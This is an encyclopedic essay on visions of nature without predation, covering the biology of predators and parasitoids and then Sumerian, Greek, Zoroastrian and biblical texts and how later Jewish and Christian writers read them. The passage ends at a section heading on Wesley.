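# Visions of Nature Without Predation in Religion, Philosophy and Utopian Thought

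## What it means to imagine nature without predation

Predation is the killing and eating of one animal by another. Many myths, scriptures and works of philosophy describe a world without it, where lions eat grass or do not exist. The oldest examples come from Sumer, in what is now southern Iraq, and are about four thousand years old. The newest come from living philosophers who think biotechnology might one day make such a world possible. Other writers have proposed no alternative world but have found predation hard to reconcile with a good God, or with the claim that life holds more pleasure than pain. Many people, past and present, have seen nothing wrong with predation, or have admired it.

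### Why predators cannot simply stop

Most animal species live by eating other creatures. *Evolution of diet across the animal tree of life* (Román‐Palacios, Scholl and Wiens, 2019) collected published diets for 1,087 kinds of animal, sampled so that each major branch of animal life counted in proportion to its number of species. About 63% were carnivorous, 32% ate plants and 3% ate both. "Carnivorous" here covers any animal that feeds on organisms unable to make their own food, so the share that hunts, as a fox hunts rabbits, must be smaller. The paper also traces diets back along the evolutionary tree and estimates that the ancestor of all living animals, more than 800 million years ago, was probably carnivorous. Some earlier researchers had concluded the opposite, though without testing the question directly. Either way, biology offers no sign of an early age in which all animals lived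 on plants, so stories that place a peaceful nature in the past need a basis other than natural history.

Some predators could get by on less meat, but obligate carnivores could not, because their bodies cannot live on plants. The domestic cat is the usual example. Cats need taurine, an amino acid that keeps their tissues intact. Most dogs make enough of it in the liver, but cats make very little, and plants contain none. Cats are also poor at making arginine, another amino acid, and because their natural food contains no starch, they have to make much of their blood sugar from protein. Li and Wu (2023), in *Amino acid nutrition and metabolism in domestic cats and dogs*, conclude that cats need either some food from animals or synthetic supplements that provide the same nutrients.

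That last clause matters for anyone who imagines a harmless cat. Cats need a set of nutrients, and *Cats and Carbohydrates* (2017) lists the belief that only animal tissue can supply them as a myth. Manufacturers already sell vegan cat food, though it may not be good enough. Mace, Nicholles and Knight (2026), in *How Nutritionally Sound Is Commercially Available Vegan Pet Food*, reviewed 54 laboratory studies of pet food, nearly all of it meat-based. In 44 of them, researchers had found nutritional faults, in vegan and meat products alike. Both sides of this literature agree that cats need taurine, and a shortage can blind a cat or damage its heart. Both also have interests to declare. One of Li and Wu's affiliations is a trade body for companies that turn animal remains into feed, and one of the reviewers belongs to a foundation that promotes sustainable pet food. Wild cats have no manufactured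 source of the nutrients they need, so they are still obligate carnivores.

Parasitoids are even harder to picture at peace. These animals, which include many wasps, have young that feed on a living host and eventually kill it. The female wasp *Cotesia glomerata* pierces a cabbage white caterpillar and lays around 20 eggs inside it. The larvae hatch and drink the caterpillar's blood while it keeps eating and growing. After 15 to 20 days they come out to pupate, and the caterpillar dies. In *Caterpillar–parasitoid interactions*, Gloder, Bourne and colleagues (2024) opened large cabbage white caterpillars shortly before the larvae were due to come out and found 18 to 37 in each.

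Biologists place parasitoids between parasites and predators, because a parasitoid kills its host, as an ordinary parasite does not, but has only one victim in its life, whereas a predator has many (*Beyond sex allocation*, 2014). Parasitoids are also extremely common. In *Quantifying the unquantifiable*, Forbes, Bagley and colleagues (2018) report that most insects with a pupal stage are attacked by at least one species of parasitoid wasp, and they argue that the order to which these wasps belong probably has more species than the beetles. A vision of nature that only reconciles the wolf with the lamb therefore leaves out a very large share of the killing.

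Imagining nature without predation means considering how predators limit the numbers of their prey, as well as what they would eat instead. A dam in Venezuela turned a stretch of forest into islands, some of which were smaller than a hectare and had no predators of vertebrates. *Ecological meltdown in predator-free forest fragments* (Terborgh and colleagues, 2001) reports that rodents, howler monkeys, iguanas and leaf-cutter ants on these islands reached 10 to 100 times their density on the nearby mainland, and that there were very few young trees. Tiny islands are an extreme case, but experiments on an ordinary scale have found effects in the same direction. *The Impact of Ants and Vertebrate Predators on Arthropods and Plants* (Sam, Tahadlova and colleagues, 2026) pooled 486 experiments, most of which used nets or cages to keep predators off plants. Without birds and bats, the insects and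 other arthropods that eat plants increased by 75% and damage to the plants by 47%. Without ants, the damage rose by 146%.

Removing predators does not always increase prey. Holt, Davies and colleagues (2008), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Predation on Animal Prey Abundance*, combined 40 British cases, almost all with birds as prey, and found 1.6 times as many prey on average where predators were missing. Common terns raised about 32 times as many chicks where there were no American mink, but in 12 of the 40 cases the prey did worse without the predator. Removing only predatory birds made no significant difference, perhaps because foxes ate what the birds would have eaten.

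When prey do multiply, something else eventually has to limit them. People released 29 reindeer on St. Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea, in 1944. By the summer of 1963 there were 6,000, and almost all of them died the following winter. The crash has two proposed explanations, neither involving predators. The familiar one is that the herd had outgrown its food. Miller, Barry and Calvert (2005), in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, reexamined the records and blamed mainly the weather, because the animals had been breeding well and weighed about as much as mainland reindeer right up to the crash. They also thought the herd was depleting its lichen and would have run into trouble before long.

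Besides being eaten, wild animals starve, fall ill, freeze and go thirsty. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, accept this but doubt the view, now common among philosophers who write on the subject, that wild lives contain more suffering than pleasure. They argue that most prey die quickly once caught, and that even slow deaths take up only minutes of a whole life. Shock may also dull the pain, as rats become less sensitive to pain in the presence of a cat. This argument is weakest for the vast numbers of animals that die very young, because they have had little life to weigh against their death. Browning and Veit say that without measurements of how animals feel, both the pessimistic and optimistic views rest on intuition. So it is uncertain how much better off animals would be in a world without predators but otherwise like ours.

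### Three outcomes and five questions

The imagined worlds differ most in what happens to the predators. In some, the predators remain but no longer kill, which can be called conversion. In Isaiah 11, in the Hebrew Bible, the wolf lives with the lamb and the lion eats straw. In others, the predators are absent, die out or humans wipe them out, while the other animals stay. This is removal, which the English animal advocate Lewis Gompertz had in mind in 1824 when he argued that the extinction of the carnivorous species would not necessarily be a bad thing. A third kind, emptying, leaves no wild animals at all, as in the paradise of some Buddhist texts, where no one is ever born as an animal.

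The outcomes differ in the biological problems they raise. Conversion would have to change predators' bodies as well as their behavior, because a cat that merely lost the urge to hunt would sicken. It also raises the question of whether a lion that grazes is still a lion in any sense that matters to people who admire lions. And it is easier to picture a lion beside an ox at the manger than to say what a converted wasp larva would do inside a caterpillar. Removal requires no new bodies, but the deer and caterpillars would multiply until hunger or a hard winter stopped them, unless their births were also limited. Emptying avoids both problems, but it eliminates the animals that the change might have been meant to help.

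Visions of nature without predation differ in who brings the change about, as well as in what becomes of the predators. It may be a god, a holy person whose presence calms the animals, or human beings with traps or laboratories. In some stories nobody does, because the world began that way. This difference affects how much people who accept the vision are expected to do themselves. Someone who expects God to tame the wolf at the end of time, for example, has no reason to try to change wolves now.

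The setting also affects what such a vision means. A peace in the distant past is something people have lost, and a story about it may serve mainly to explain how things went wrong. A peace in the future is something to hope for or work towards, and one in another world, such as a heaven, may imply no judgement on how this world ought to run.

People may imagine nature without predation for their own benefit rather than for the sake of the prey. A shepherd who dreams of a country without wolves is quite possibly thinking of the sheep as property. The phrase "predation problem" is used today for both kinds of concern. Philosophers use it for the question of whether humans ought to protect wild prey, while wildlife managers use it for coyotes that take lambs and seals that raid salmon farms. An image in which travellers sleep safely in the woods and flocks need no guard describes a world that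 is safer for people, but not necessarily for deer. An image is clear evidence of concern for the prey only when they gain something that is of no use to people.

The remaining question is whether the author meant it literally. Wolves and lambs can stand for strong and weak nations, or for violent and gentle people, and readers of the same text have often disagreed about whether it describes real animals. A writer who uses peaceful animals to represent a good society still expects the audience to find peaceful animals attractive, but that is much weaker evidence of a wish to end predation than a writer saying that actual wolves should stop killing.

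### From an image to a plan

Many of these images belong to religious traditions that must explain why a good and all-powerful God made a world containing so much that looks cruel. An attempt to do so is called a theodicy. Predation is difficult to explain in a theodicy because the usual appeal to human wickedness does not obviously account for a stoat killing a rabbit. One response is that predation serves a purpose. The English clergyman William Paley argued in 1802 that it checks animals that would otherwise breed beyond what the land could feed, and evidence from the Venezuelan islands partly supports his factual claim. Another response is that God never intended animals to kill and will one day put a stop to it. An author who imagines harmless animals to support this second argument may have cared more about defending God than about the animals.

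Visions of nature without predation can show what people value, mostly because imagination is free of the limits that govern behaviour. People have never been able to make lions harmless, so nothing they have done with lions shows whether they would want to. A story about paradise can have whatever animals its teller likes. If tellers in places with little contact kept arriving at a world without killing, that would suggest a widely shared dislike of it. But stories travel, so many versions may be copies of a single idea, and the people who wrote them down were few and seldom typical. A collection of peaceful images will also look unanimous if it leaves out the admirers of hawks and lions.

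Writers who describe a world without predation do not always want one. In 1903 the Scottish philosopher David Ritchie described a world in which humans protected the weaker animals by killing the carnivores, or by confining them on vegetarian diets until they starved. He was mocking the idea that animals have rights, and he meant the scene to put readers off. Other writers describe tame lions because they inherited the image from their tradition, or because it makes a good picture.

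A person can wish for a world without predation and still decide not to interfere with predators. Gompertz wrote that he would try to stop one animal from killing another if he saw it happen, but admitted that he might be wrong to do so. In 1973 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, asked whether humans should keep lions from killing gazelles, replied that interference would probably add to the suffering, because nobody could foresee its effects on everything else that lived there. He added that people would be justified in interfering if they could reasonably expect it to reduce suffering in the long run.

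Because wishing for something differs from planning it, people speak of extrapolated values, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and had reflected longer. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for what a very capable AI should aim at, is a later technical version of this idea. Someone who sees a film of wild dogs eating an antelope alive might wish that such things never happened. That first reaction doesn't show whether the person would drop the wish on learning what happens to a forest without predators, or keep it and make it more precise, so that it covered births as well as deaths and wasps as well as dogs.

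## Harmless or absent beasts in Sumerian, Greek and Iranian myth

The oldest surviving versions of this wish are far less precise. Most are a few lines long and belong to works about something else, so the surrounding lines are usually the best guide to how their writers felt about the animals.

### Dilmun before the water came

*Enki and Ninhursanga*, a Sumerian poem about a god and a goddess, opens in Dilmun, the island now called Bahrain. Scribes were copying the poem in the early second millennium BC. In the Electronic Text Corpus of Sumerian Literature's translation, Dilmun is pure and untouched. The lion does not slay there, and the wolf does not carry off lambs. Nobody complains of sore eyes, headaches or old age, and nobody wails on the outskirts of the city.

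Many modern readers have taken this for a paradise. Konstantopoulos, in *Gods in the Margins*, notes that the poet praises Dilmun with the same three words, roughly "pure", "clean" and "bright", that close Sumerian purification spells. She also infers from the lack of mourning that nobody dies there. But Dilmun has no fresh water, and when Enki gives the city to his daughter Ninsikila, she asks what good it is to her without a quay, fields or furrows. Dilmun grows grain and becomes a port only when the salt pools turn fresh. Konstantopoulos therefore thinks the poem fits awkwardly as a paradise myth, and Alster (1983), in *Dilmun, Bahrain, and the Alleged Paradise in Sumerian Myth and Literature*, denied that it depicts a paradise.

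Alternatively, Dilmun may be a world not yet in working order, and the lines around the lion and the wolf give this reading some support. The raven does not yet caw and the partridge does not cackle. The dog has not learned to make young goats curl up, the pig has not learned that grain is food, and birds do not eat the malt that a widow has spread on her roof. Some of these absences would please a farmer, since pigs and birds steal grain. But a dog that has to learn how to handle young goats sounds like a herding dog, which a farmer would want, and a silent raven benefits no one. Dilmun also lacks a herald on his rounds and a singer. A world where nothing has taken up its usual occupation would explain the whole list, including the headaches, whereas a paradise would explain only part of it.

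On this reading, the lion is harmless for the same reason that the raven is quiet, and the poet is not necessarily praising either. The poet soon moves on to Enki's sexual adventures and never says when lions began to kill. The wolf's prey are lambs, which have owners, but the lion's prey is not specified.

### A spell for the lord of Aratta

Another Sumerian poem leaves out dangerous animals altogether. Enmerkar, the legendary king of Uruk, wants gold and lapis lazuli from Aratta, a rich city beyond the mountains, so he sends a messenger to threaten it with destruction and then chant a spell. In the Electronic Text Corpus of Sumerian Literature's *Enmerkar and the lord of Aratta*, the spell describes a day with no snake, scorpion, hyena, lion, dog or wolf, so there is no fear. Man has no rival, and all the lands address the god Enlil in a single language.

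Scholars disagree about when that day is. Kramer (1944), in *Sumerian Mythology*, took it for a lost era of universal peace, before people knew fear and their languages divided. Konstantopoulos also places it before ordinary history, and thinks that Enki then turns one language into many. Vanstiphout (2003), in *Epics of Sumerian Kings*, translates the passage as a prophecy in which Enki turns many languages into one. Vanstiphout admits that the grammar allows either reading, but argues from the plot that a memory of the distant past would not help Enmerkar. A future in which everyone speaks Sumerian, on this argument, suits a king who is demanding obedience and who later in the poem invents writing.

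Whether the passage describes the past or the future, its peace is for people. The list of absent animals begins with the snake and the scorpion, which threaten a barefoot farmer at least as much as his flock, and the result of the animals' absence is that humans have nothing to fear. The passage does not mention sheep, let alone wild prey such as gazelles. If Vanstiphout is right, the conqueror also sets the terms of this peace.

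Sumerian scribes did not object to predators as such. A companion poem, which Vanstiphout also translates, tells how a sorcerer from Aratta dries up the milk of Sumer's cows and goats, so that the calves and kids starve. A wise woman named Sagburu challenges him beside the Euphrates, and both throw fish spawn into the river. He draws out a carp, and she draws out an eagle that carries it off. Her wolf then takes his ewe and lamb, and her lion takes his cow and calf. In two more rounds he loses an ibex, a wild sheep and a young gazelle. Vanstiphout sees the contest as a victory for nourishment, because the sorcerer had cut off the food supply and Sagburu's animals win by eating. The poet shows sympathy for the hungry calf, which moos heart-rendingly for milk, but about forty lines later treats it as part of Sagburu's triumph when her lion drags away another calf.

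### The Greek and Roman golden age

Greek writers told of a golden age under Cronus, the father of Zeus. The earliest account is in the *Works and Days* of Hesiod, a poet of about 700 BC. It describes a golden race that lives without toil or old age while the fields bear crops on their own, but it does not describe predators as tame. Later in the poem, Hesiod says Zeus decreed that fish, beasts and birds should eat one another, since there is no justice among them, but gave justice to humans. Hesiod is addressing his brother, with whom he has quarrelled over an inheritance, and urging him to stop behaving like an animal.

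Hesiod accepts predation as the law of Zeus, but he also gives the most vivid picture of a victim in any of these works. In a fable earlier in the poem, a hawk carries off a nightingale, who weeps pitifully, pierced by its talons, and the hawk tells her that only a fool resists the stronger. The nightingale, however, seems to stand for people at the mercy of powerful men. Some eight centuries later, the Greek writer Plutarch set out an argument, based on Hesiod's lines on justice, that humans cannot wrong animals.

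Empedocles, a Sicilian philosopher of the fifth century BC, held that the same law applies to humans and beasts. Aristotle cites him for the view that the ban on killing living things holds everywhere and for everyone. Fragments of his verse describe an age when Aphrodite was queen and nobody slaughtered bulls at her altar. In another fragment, which editors usually connect with the same age, all the beasts and birds were tame and gentle towards humans. This leaves open whether they preyed on one another.

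Empedocles believed that souls pass from body to body, so a father who sacrifices an animal may be cutting his own son's throat. By that reasoning, a wolf eating its prey would be as dreadful as a man eating meat, but Empedocles addressed his warning only to people. He also thought a lion was the best animal for a soul to become, which is hard to reconcile with any disgust at carnivores.

Plato went further and clearly described peace among the animals themselves. In the *Statesman*, written in the fourth century BC, a visitor from Elea describes an age of Cronus when the universe turned in the opposite direction. Divine spirits each looked after a herd of animals and supplied everything it needed, so no animal was wild and none ate another. Plato also avoids the problem of keeping animal numbers in balance, perhaps without meaning to, since creatures in that age came up out of the earth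 instead of breeding. He was aware of the problem, because in his *Protagoras*, a myth about animals as they are now has the Titan Epimetheus make the hunters slow to breed and the hunted prolific, so that no kind dies out.

The spirits in the *Statesman* controlled the animals' behavior but did not change their nature. When the god let go of the universe and the spirits withdrew, the animals that were fierce by nature turned savage and preyed on humans, who were too weak to defend themselves. The visitor leaves open whether life under Cronus was better. People could talk with the animals then, and he says they were far happier than we are if they used those conversations to become wise, but not if they only ate, drank and told stories. His main subject is kingship. He and his companion had defined a king as a herdsman of people, and he tells the myth to show that only a god could do that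 job.

The Roman poet Virgil moved the golden age into the future. His fourth *Eclogue*, from about 40 BC, predicts that it will return with the birth of a child. Goats will bring their milk home by themselves, cattle will not fear great lions, and the serpent will die, along with poisonous plants. Virgil does not say whether the lions will be tame or gone. Some readers have suspected an echo of Isaiah 11, which might have reached him through Greek oracles. The animals that benefit from the change are livestock, and they remain useful to people. Later in the poem, rams grow wool that is already purple or yellow, so no one has to dye it.

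It is doubtful how literally Roman readers took this. Virgil's contemporary Horace put cattle that do not fear lions in a list of things that will never happen, along with tigers mating with deer. About ten years after the *Eclogue*, Virgil himself gave predation a purpose in his *Georgics*, where Jupiter orders wolves to prowl and puts venom in snakes as part of a plan to make life hard enough that people would have to invent the arts.

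### Ahriman's wolves

In Zoroastrianism, the main religion of Iran before Islam, the good god Ohrmazd made the world, the evil spirit Ahriman broke into it, and the harmful animals belong to Ahriman. The fullest accounts are in Middle Persian books, many of which priests compiled in the ninth century AD from older material. The Bundahishn, a book about creation, makes the wolf Ahriman's work and counts the lion, the tiger and even the cat among the wolf's kinds. In the *Selections of Zadspram* (online edition, 1995), which E. W. West translated in the nineteenth century, snakes, scorpions and lizards cover every needle's point of ground when Ahriman attacks. Tishtar, who commands the rain, then kills all of them except the reptiles, which escape into the mud.

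Zoroastrians had a duty to help destroy the evil spirit's creatures. Herodotus, a Greek historian of the fifth century BC, reports that the Magi, the Iranian priests, competed to kill the most ants, snakes and other creeping things. The Vendidad, a Zoroastrian book of religious law, requires anyone who kills an otter to kill ten thousand snakes, and similar numbers of frogs and ants, as part of the penance. It also praises the hedgehog for killing thousands of the evil spirit's creatures every night. So a Zoroastrian could approve of one animal killing another if the evil spirit had made the victim.

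Animals on the good side do receive pity. In the *Selections*, when Ahriman comes for the first ox, Ohrmazd gives her a narcotic to eat so that she will suffer less. After she dies, her soul follows him up to the sky, crying out as loudly as an army of a thousand, and asks who will look after the creatures now. No other work discussed here has a god who relieves an animal's pain. But the ox is the most useful of farm animals, and the evil spirit himself kills her, rather than a predator.

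In Zoroastrian belief, the history of the world ends with a renewal, in which good defeats evil and the dead rise. Almut Hintze's Encyclopaedia Iranica article *FRAŠŌ.KƎRƎTI* traces the idea from the oldest hymns, whose poets may have expected to see the renewal in their own lifetimes. A later hymn promises a life without age or decay, in which Wholeness and Immortality overcome Hunger and Thirst.

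People prepare for it by eating less. According to the Bundahishn, the first human couple lived on water, then plants, then milk and finally meat, and humanity will give these up in reverse order until it needs no food at all. In the Denkard, a large compilation of religious learning, the last saviour has 57 years, during which people will live on plants for 17 years, water for 30 and spiritual food for 10. The main motive is to starve the demon of greed, who lives on human appetite. Zadspram adds a motive that concerns the animals. In his account, a divine being comes down to tell people that slaughtering cattle is a grave sin. Even so, Hintze recounts that the saviour and his helpers sacrifice one more ox and mix its fat with a sacred plant to make the food that gives everyone immortality.

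The wolves do not share in the new life. In the Pahlavi Rivayat, another Middle Persian compilation, all the wolves of the world merge into one enormous wolf, which the faithful destroy. In the following millennium the snakes merge and die in the same way. In the Bahman Yasht, a book of prophecies, the dragon Azi Dahaka breaks out of his prison and swallows a third of the people, cattle and sheep before a hero kills him. In some of the books, human sinners stay damned for ever, but in others, Hintze notes, a river of molten metal burns the evil out of them and they join in praising Ohrmazd. Even hell becomes part of the renewed world. The wolf has no way to become anything else in these accounts because its maker made it harmful, unlike a sinner, who is a creature of Ohrmazd gone wrong and can be put right.

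### What wild prey gain

The texts treat dangerous animals differently, depending on how they explain the harm these animals do. Plato's animals are fierce by nature, but a good keeper can restrain them, so they can stay. The Zoroastrian wolf is evil from the start and has to die. The Sumerian spell does not explain why wolves are dangerous and describes a world without them.

None of the three myths dwells on how wild prey would benefit. Plato comes closest. He says that animals did not eat one another, which must include deer and hares, but he mentions this as a sign of good management and does not describe their relief. The other beneficiaries are lambs, cattle and travellers.

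Two Roman poems describe a peace that benefits wild animals at human expense. In Virgil's fifth *Eclogue*, the shepherd Daphnis becomes a god, and because he loves peace, wolves do not ambush the flock and nets do not trap deer. Shepherds benefit from the safety of their sheep but lose their venison. A generation later, Ovid gives the philosopher Pythagoras a speech against eating meat, which recalls a golden age when birds flew in safety, hares wandered the fields unafraid and no fish hung from a hook. The animals' freedom from fear is part of the ideal, but the dangers that Virgil and Ovid remove for deer, hares and fish are mostly human ones. In the usual text of Ovid's poem, meat-eating begins when some unknown person envies the lions their food, so lions were apparently killing throughout the golden age. Pythagoras does not ask them to stop, and he even allows people to kill a beast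 that attacks them, as long as they do not eat it.

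## Isaiah's peaceable kingdom and its readers

The lion that eats straw in the book of Isaiah is now the best-known picture of a predator at peace, whereas the lions of Ovid's golden age apparently went on killing. The prophet Isaiah lived in Jerusalem in the eighth century BC, when the Assyrian empire threatened the small kingdom of Judah. Many scholars think that later writers added much of the book. Jews and Christians have read the lines about the lion as a promise from God, so they have had more reason to ask whether the animals are real than anyone had with the animals of Dilmun.

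### The king and the herd

Isaiah 11 begins with a king. A shoot will grow from the stump of Jesse, King David's father, meaning that a royal family cut down like a tree will produce one more ruler. This ruler judges the poor fairly and kills the wicked with the breath of his lips. The animals appear only after this. In the Revised Standard Version, which Hawkins's *The Peaceable Kingdom* prints beside its commentary, the wolf lives with the lamb, the leopard lies down with the kid, and a little child leads the calf, the lion and the fatling together. The cow and the bear feed, their young lie down together, and the lion eats straw like the ox. A baby plays over the hole of an asp. They will not "hurt or destroy" on God's holy mountain, because the earth will be full of the knowledge of the Lord.

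*Wolf and Lamb*, in First Things, points out that the animals in the first group share a resting place, while those in the second also share their food. Sharing food is much harder because it requires a new body as well as a new temperament, and the poet seems to have recognized this.

All the prey in the list are livestock, and the other possible victims are human children. No wild prey such as deer or gazelle appears, though both lived in the country. The lines describe a country where a farmer would lose neither a lamb nor a child to wild animals. The child who leads the animals is doing a herdboy's job, so the wolf, the leopard and the lion are in effect part of the flock. A fatling is an animal being fattened for slaughter, and the poet does not say that its owner will spare it. (At least one ancient copy has a verb instead of "fatling", so that the calf and the lion feed together.)

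The peace does not extend to all people either. Five verses after the mention of the holy mountain, the returning exiles of Israel and Judah swoop down on the Philistines and plunder the peoples of the east.

Chapter 65, which most scholars date to after the Jews' return from exile in Babylon, has a shorter version. God makes new heavens and a new earth, where the wolf and the lamb feed together and the lion again eats straw. The serpent eats dust, its punishment in the garden of Eden, so it is harmless but still punished. People still die, though anyone who dies at a hundred counts as young. Chapter 35 instead promises the exiles a road home with no lions on it. Predators are thus made harmless in some passages and removed in another, which suggests that the book's writers cared more about people's safety than about what became of lions.

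### The first diet and the God who feeds lions

The straw that Isaiah's lion eats recalls the first chapter of Genesis, where God gives grain and fruit to humans and green plants to every beast, bird and creeping thing. The passage does not mention what fish eat. Some scholars think it means only that all animals, including meat-eaters, ultimately depend on plants for food. On the plainer reading, nothing on land ate meat in the beginning. That peace is wider than Isaiah's because it includes wild prey such as deer as well as lambs, but the writer does not describe what the deer felt or any danger they escaped.

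After the Flood, in Genesis 9, God allows humans to eat animals, though not their blood, and makes every animal fear humans. He also says he will hold to account any animal that kills a person. He neither permits nor forbids animals to eat one another. Genesis doesn't explain how they began to do so, so readers who took the plant diet of Genesis 1 literally had to find their own explanation.

In other biblical books, God promises to keep people safe by removing dangerous animals. In Leviticus 26:6 he tells the Israelites that he will rid the land of harmful beasts if they keep his laws, and later in the chapter he threatens to send wild animals against their children and cattle if they do not. In Ezekiel 34:25 he makes a covenant of peace and banishes the wild beasts so that his people can sleep in the woods. Ezekiel also uses sheep in that chapter to stand for the people of Israel, whom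 wild beasts eat because their shepherds have neglected them, and this supports reading Isaiah's wolf as a metaphor.

Yet the Bible also praises God for feeding predators. In Psalm 104 the young lions roar for their prey and seek their food from God, then return to their dens at sunrise, when people go out to work. The poet counts this among the things God made in wisdom. In the book of Job, a man who has lost his children and his health demands to know why, and God replies with a long speech about animals. God asks whether Job can hunt prey for the lion, and whether he taught the eagle to nest on a crag, where its young suck up blood. Most of the animals in the speech are wild and of no use to Job, and God uses them to show him how little of the world exists for his sake.

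*Animal Pain and the Evidential Problem of Natural Evil* cites God's speech to Job as evidence that God is concerned for all creatures and feeds them when they are hungry. The speech is good evidence of concern for lions, but neither poet mentions the animal that the lion eats. A reader who accepts the whole Bible has to explain why God first gave lions plants to eat, now gives them prey, and will one day give them straw.

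### Two rabbis on the harmful beasts

In Leviticus 26:6, translated literally, God says he will make harmful beasts "cease" from the land. The Sifra, a Jewish commentary on Leviticus from about the third century AD, records a disagreement between two second-century rabbis over what this means. In the translation in the Steinsaltz Center's *Banishing Wild Animals*, Rabbi Yehuda holds that God will eliminate the beasts, while Rabbi Shimon holds that God will restrain them from doing harm. Shimon argues that it is greater praise of God if harmful beasts exist but harm nobody than if there are none, and the commentary quotes Isaiah's wolf and lamb in support. The passage continues in Sefaria's *Sifra, Bechukotai, Chapter 2*, which says that a child will one day reach into an adder's eye and draw the bile out of its mouth.

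Yehuda expects God to remove the wolves, while Shimon thinks God will tame them because that would do God more credit than destroying them. Shimon's argument does not depend on the interests of wolves or lambs, although the wolves do benefit.

Rabbis still teach the passage. Weinreb (2026) retells the dispute and remembers a sixth-grade teacher who translated the beasts into Yiddish as *vilder chayes*. *Taming the Wild*, a short reading from the Hasidic movement Chabad, agrees with Shimon that there will still be wolves but they will not be predatory. For the present, it advises people to transform what is wild in themselves instead of destroying it, which they could do without expecting wolves to change.

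### Real lions or hostile nations

Shimon's reading requires actual wolves, but by his time some Christians already read the animals as symbols for people. In *Against Heresies (Book V, Chapter 33)*, written in about 180, Irenaeus, the bishop of Lyon, says he knows people who take the animals to be savage men of various nations who come to believe and then live at peace with the righteous. He agrees that this is already happening, but says that when the dead rise, the words will apply to the animals too, and they will go back to the food that God first gave them.

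Irenaeus was defending the belief that the saved will have real bodies on a real earth, against Christians who expected a purely spiritual salvation. In the kingdom he describes, vines have ten thousand branches and grapes call out to be picked. He uses the lion's diet to show how good the harvest will be, reasoning that if the straw is good enough for a lion, the wheat must be magnificent. The animals will also be in perfect subjection to humans. Irenaeus expected a literal end to predation, but he shows no sign of pity for the prey in this chapter.

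The most influential figurative reading in Judaism comes from Maimonides, a philosopher and legal scholar in twelfth-century Egypt. In his code of Jewish law, in the translation given in *Chapter 5 Studies in Rambam Hilchos Melachim Ch 12*, he warns readers not to expect the Messiah to change anything in the natural order. He calls Isaiah's words "an allegory and a riddle". The wolf and the leopard stand for the wicked nations among whom Israel will live securely, a reading he supports with a verse of Jeremiah in which a wolf and a leopard attack the people's cities. The lion that eats straw stands for nations that stop plundering and eat only what is permitted to them.

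Maimonides gave the lines a broader meaning in his *Guide for the Perplexed*, which Sacred Texts reproduces in English. He argues that people injure one another out of ignorance, as a blind man without a guide stumbles into others, and that the wolf will live with the lamb when people know the truth. This reading has a firm basis in Isaiah, who gives the knowledge of the Lord as the reason nobody will hurt or destroy. The argument applies more easily to people than to animals, since it is hard to see how more knowledge would stop an actual wolf from killing.

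Abraham ben David of Posquières, a Provençal rabbi of the same century known as the Ra'avad, objected that the promise about harmful beasts in Leviticus is part of the Torah, the first five books of the Bible. Divrei Chaim (2025), a blog on rabbinic texts, relays the explanation that the Ra'avad allowed readers to treat a prophet's words as a parable but not to set aside the plain meaning of the Torah. For the same reason, he read literally the rule in Exodus that a householder may not kill a thief after sunrise. His argument is about how to read an authoritative book, so it would persuade only someone who gives Leviticus more authority than Isaiah.

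Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Catalan rabbi, gave an account of how predation began, which Genesis leaves out. In the translation by the Center for Modern Torah Leadership, he sides with Rabbi Shimon and says that when its people keep the commandments, the land of Israel will be as the world was before Adam sinned, when animals did not prey on anything. Because of the sin, God decreed that animals would prey on humans, and the desire to hunt became part of their nature, so they came to prey on one another too. Nahmanides compares this to the well-known fact that a beast becomes worse once it has eaten a person. After the Flood, God warned animals against shedding human blood but not one another's, so they kept preying on one another.

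On this account, a wolf that grazes would be returning to its original nature, so conversion would not destroy what a wolf is. But the account also makes predation an acquired habit, which is inconsistent with the anatomy of cats. Nahmanides also puts humans at the centre of the story, since in his telling animals began to eat one another as a by-product of being allowed to eat us. The change he describes is for the land of Israel, and the Center for Modern Torah Leadership leaves open whether he expected it anywhere else, or whether he expected it to happen literally at all.

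### Aquinas and a world without animals

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Italian theologian whose work became the standard for Catholic thought, rejected the idea that lions were harmless in Eden or would be at the end of history. In his *Summa Theologiae* he asks *Whether Adam in the state of innocence had mastership over the animals*, and considers the objection that sheep and wolves, being enemies, could not have had the same master. Some people answered that fierce animals were tame before Adam sinned, even towards other animals. Aquinas calls this quite unreasonable, because he thinks human sin did not change the nature of animals, so lions and falcons never lived on plants. He reads the green plants of Genesis as food for some animals, not all. He argues that Adam could still have been master of both predators and prey, as a falconer is master of both his falcon and the chickens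 he feeds it.

Aquinas did not regret predation. *The Fittingness of Including Animals in the Glorified Universe* (Weed, 2025) quotes a passage about why God permits evil, in which Aquinas remarks that a lion could not stay alive unless it killed the ass. In his view, the universe is better with lions in it, even though they kill other animals.

In Aquinas's account, predation ends because the renewed world is emptied of animals, though not out of pity for them. *Whether the plants and animals will remain in this renewal* is a question in a supplement that his followers compiled after his death from one of his early works. It argues that God will renew the world for the sake of humans, who will then live for ever and need neither food nor clothing, so animals will have no further use. Animals also cannot last, because their souls perish with their bodies. Aquinas rejects the suggestion that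 they deserve a reward for their service, because they have no free will and so cannot earn anything. Elsewhere, as Weed shows, he expects a fire to consume the animals still alive on the last day.

Weed thinks Aquinas's own principles support the opposite conclusion. Aquinas holds that goodness tends to share itself and that God's nature never changes, so if it befits God that animals exist now, it will still befit God after the renewal. Animal bodies decay, but so do human ones, and in Aquinas's view an immortal soul cannot by itself prevent this. If God preserves human bodies by his own power, he could do the same for a dog's. This is a strong reply to the claim that animals cannot last, but it shows only that it would be fitting for God to keep them, and Aquinas thinks God is free not to do what is fitting. Weed does not argue that dead animals will rise, and suggests that perhaps only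 those alive on the last day would be included, which would leave out the prey of earlier ages.

John Calvin, the sixteenth-century reformer, disagreed with Aquinas about predation before the Fall. *Animal Pain and the Evidential Problem of Natural Evil* quotes his commentary on Paul's letter to the Romans, where he says that blameless creatures undergo punishment for human sins. In his commentary on Isaiah, he takes the wolves and lions mainly as violent people whom Christ will make gentle, but he adds that no animal would have lived on blood if sin had not spoiled the world. He declined to say whether individual animals will live for ever and thought it useless to pursue the question.

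### Wesley and the painted butterfly

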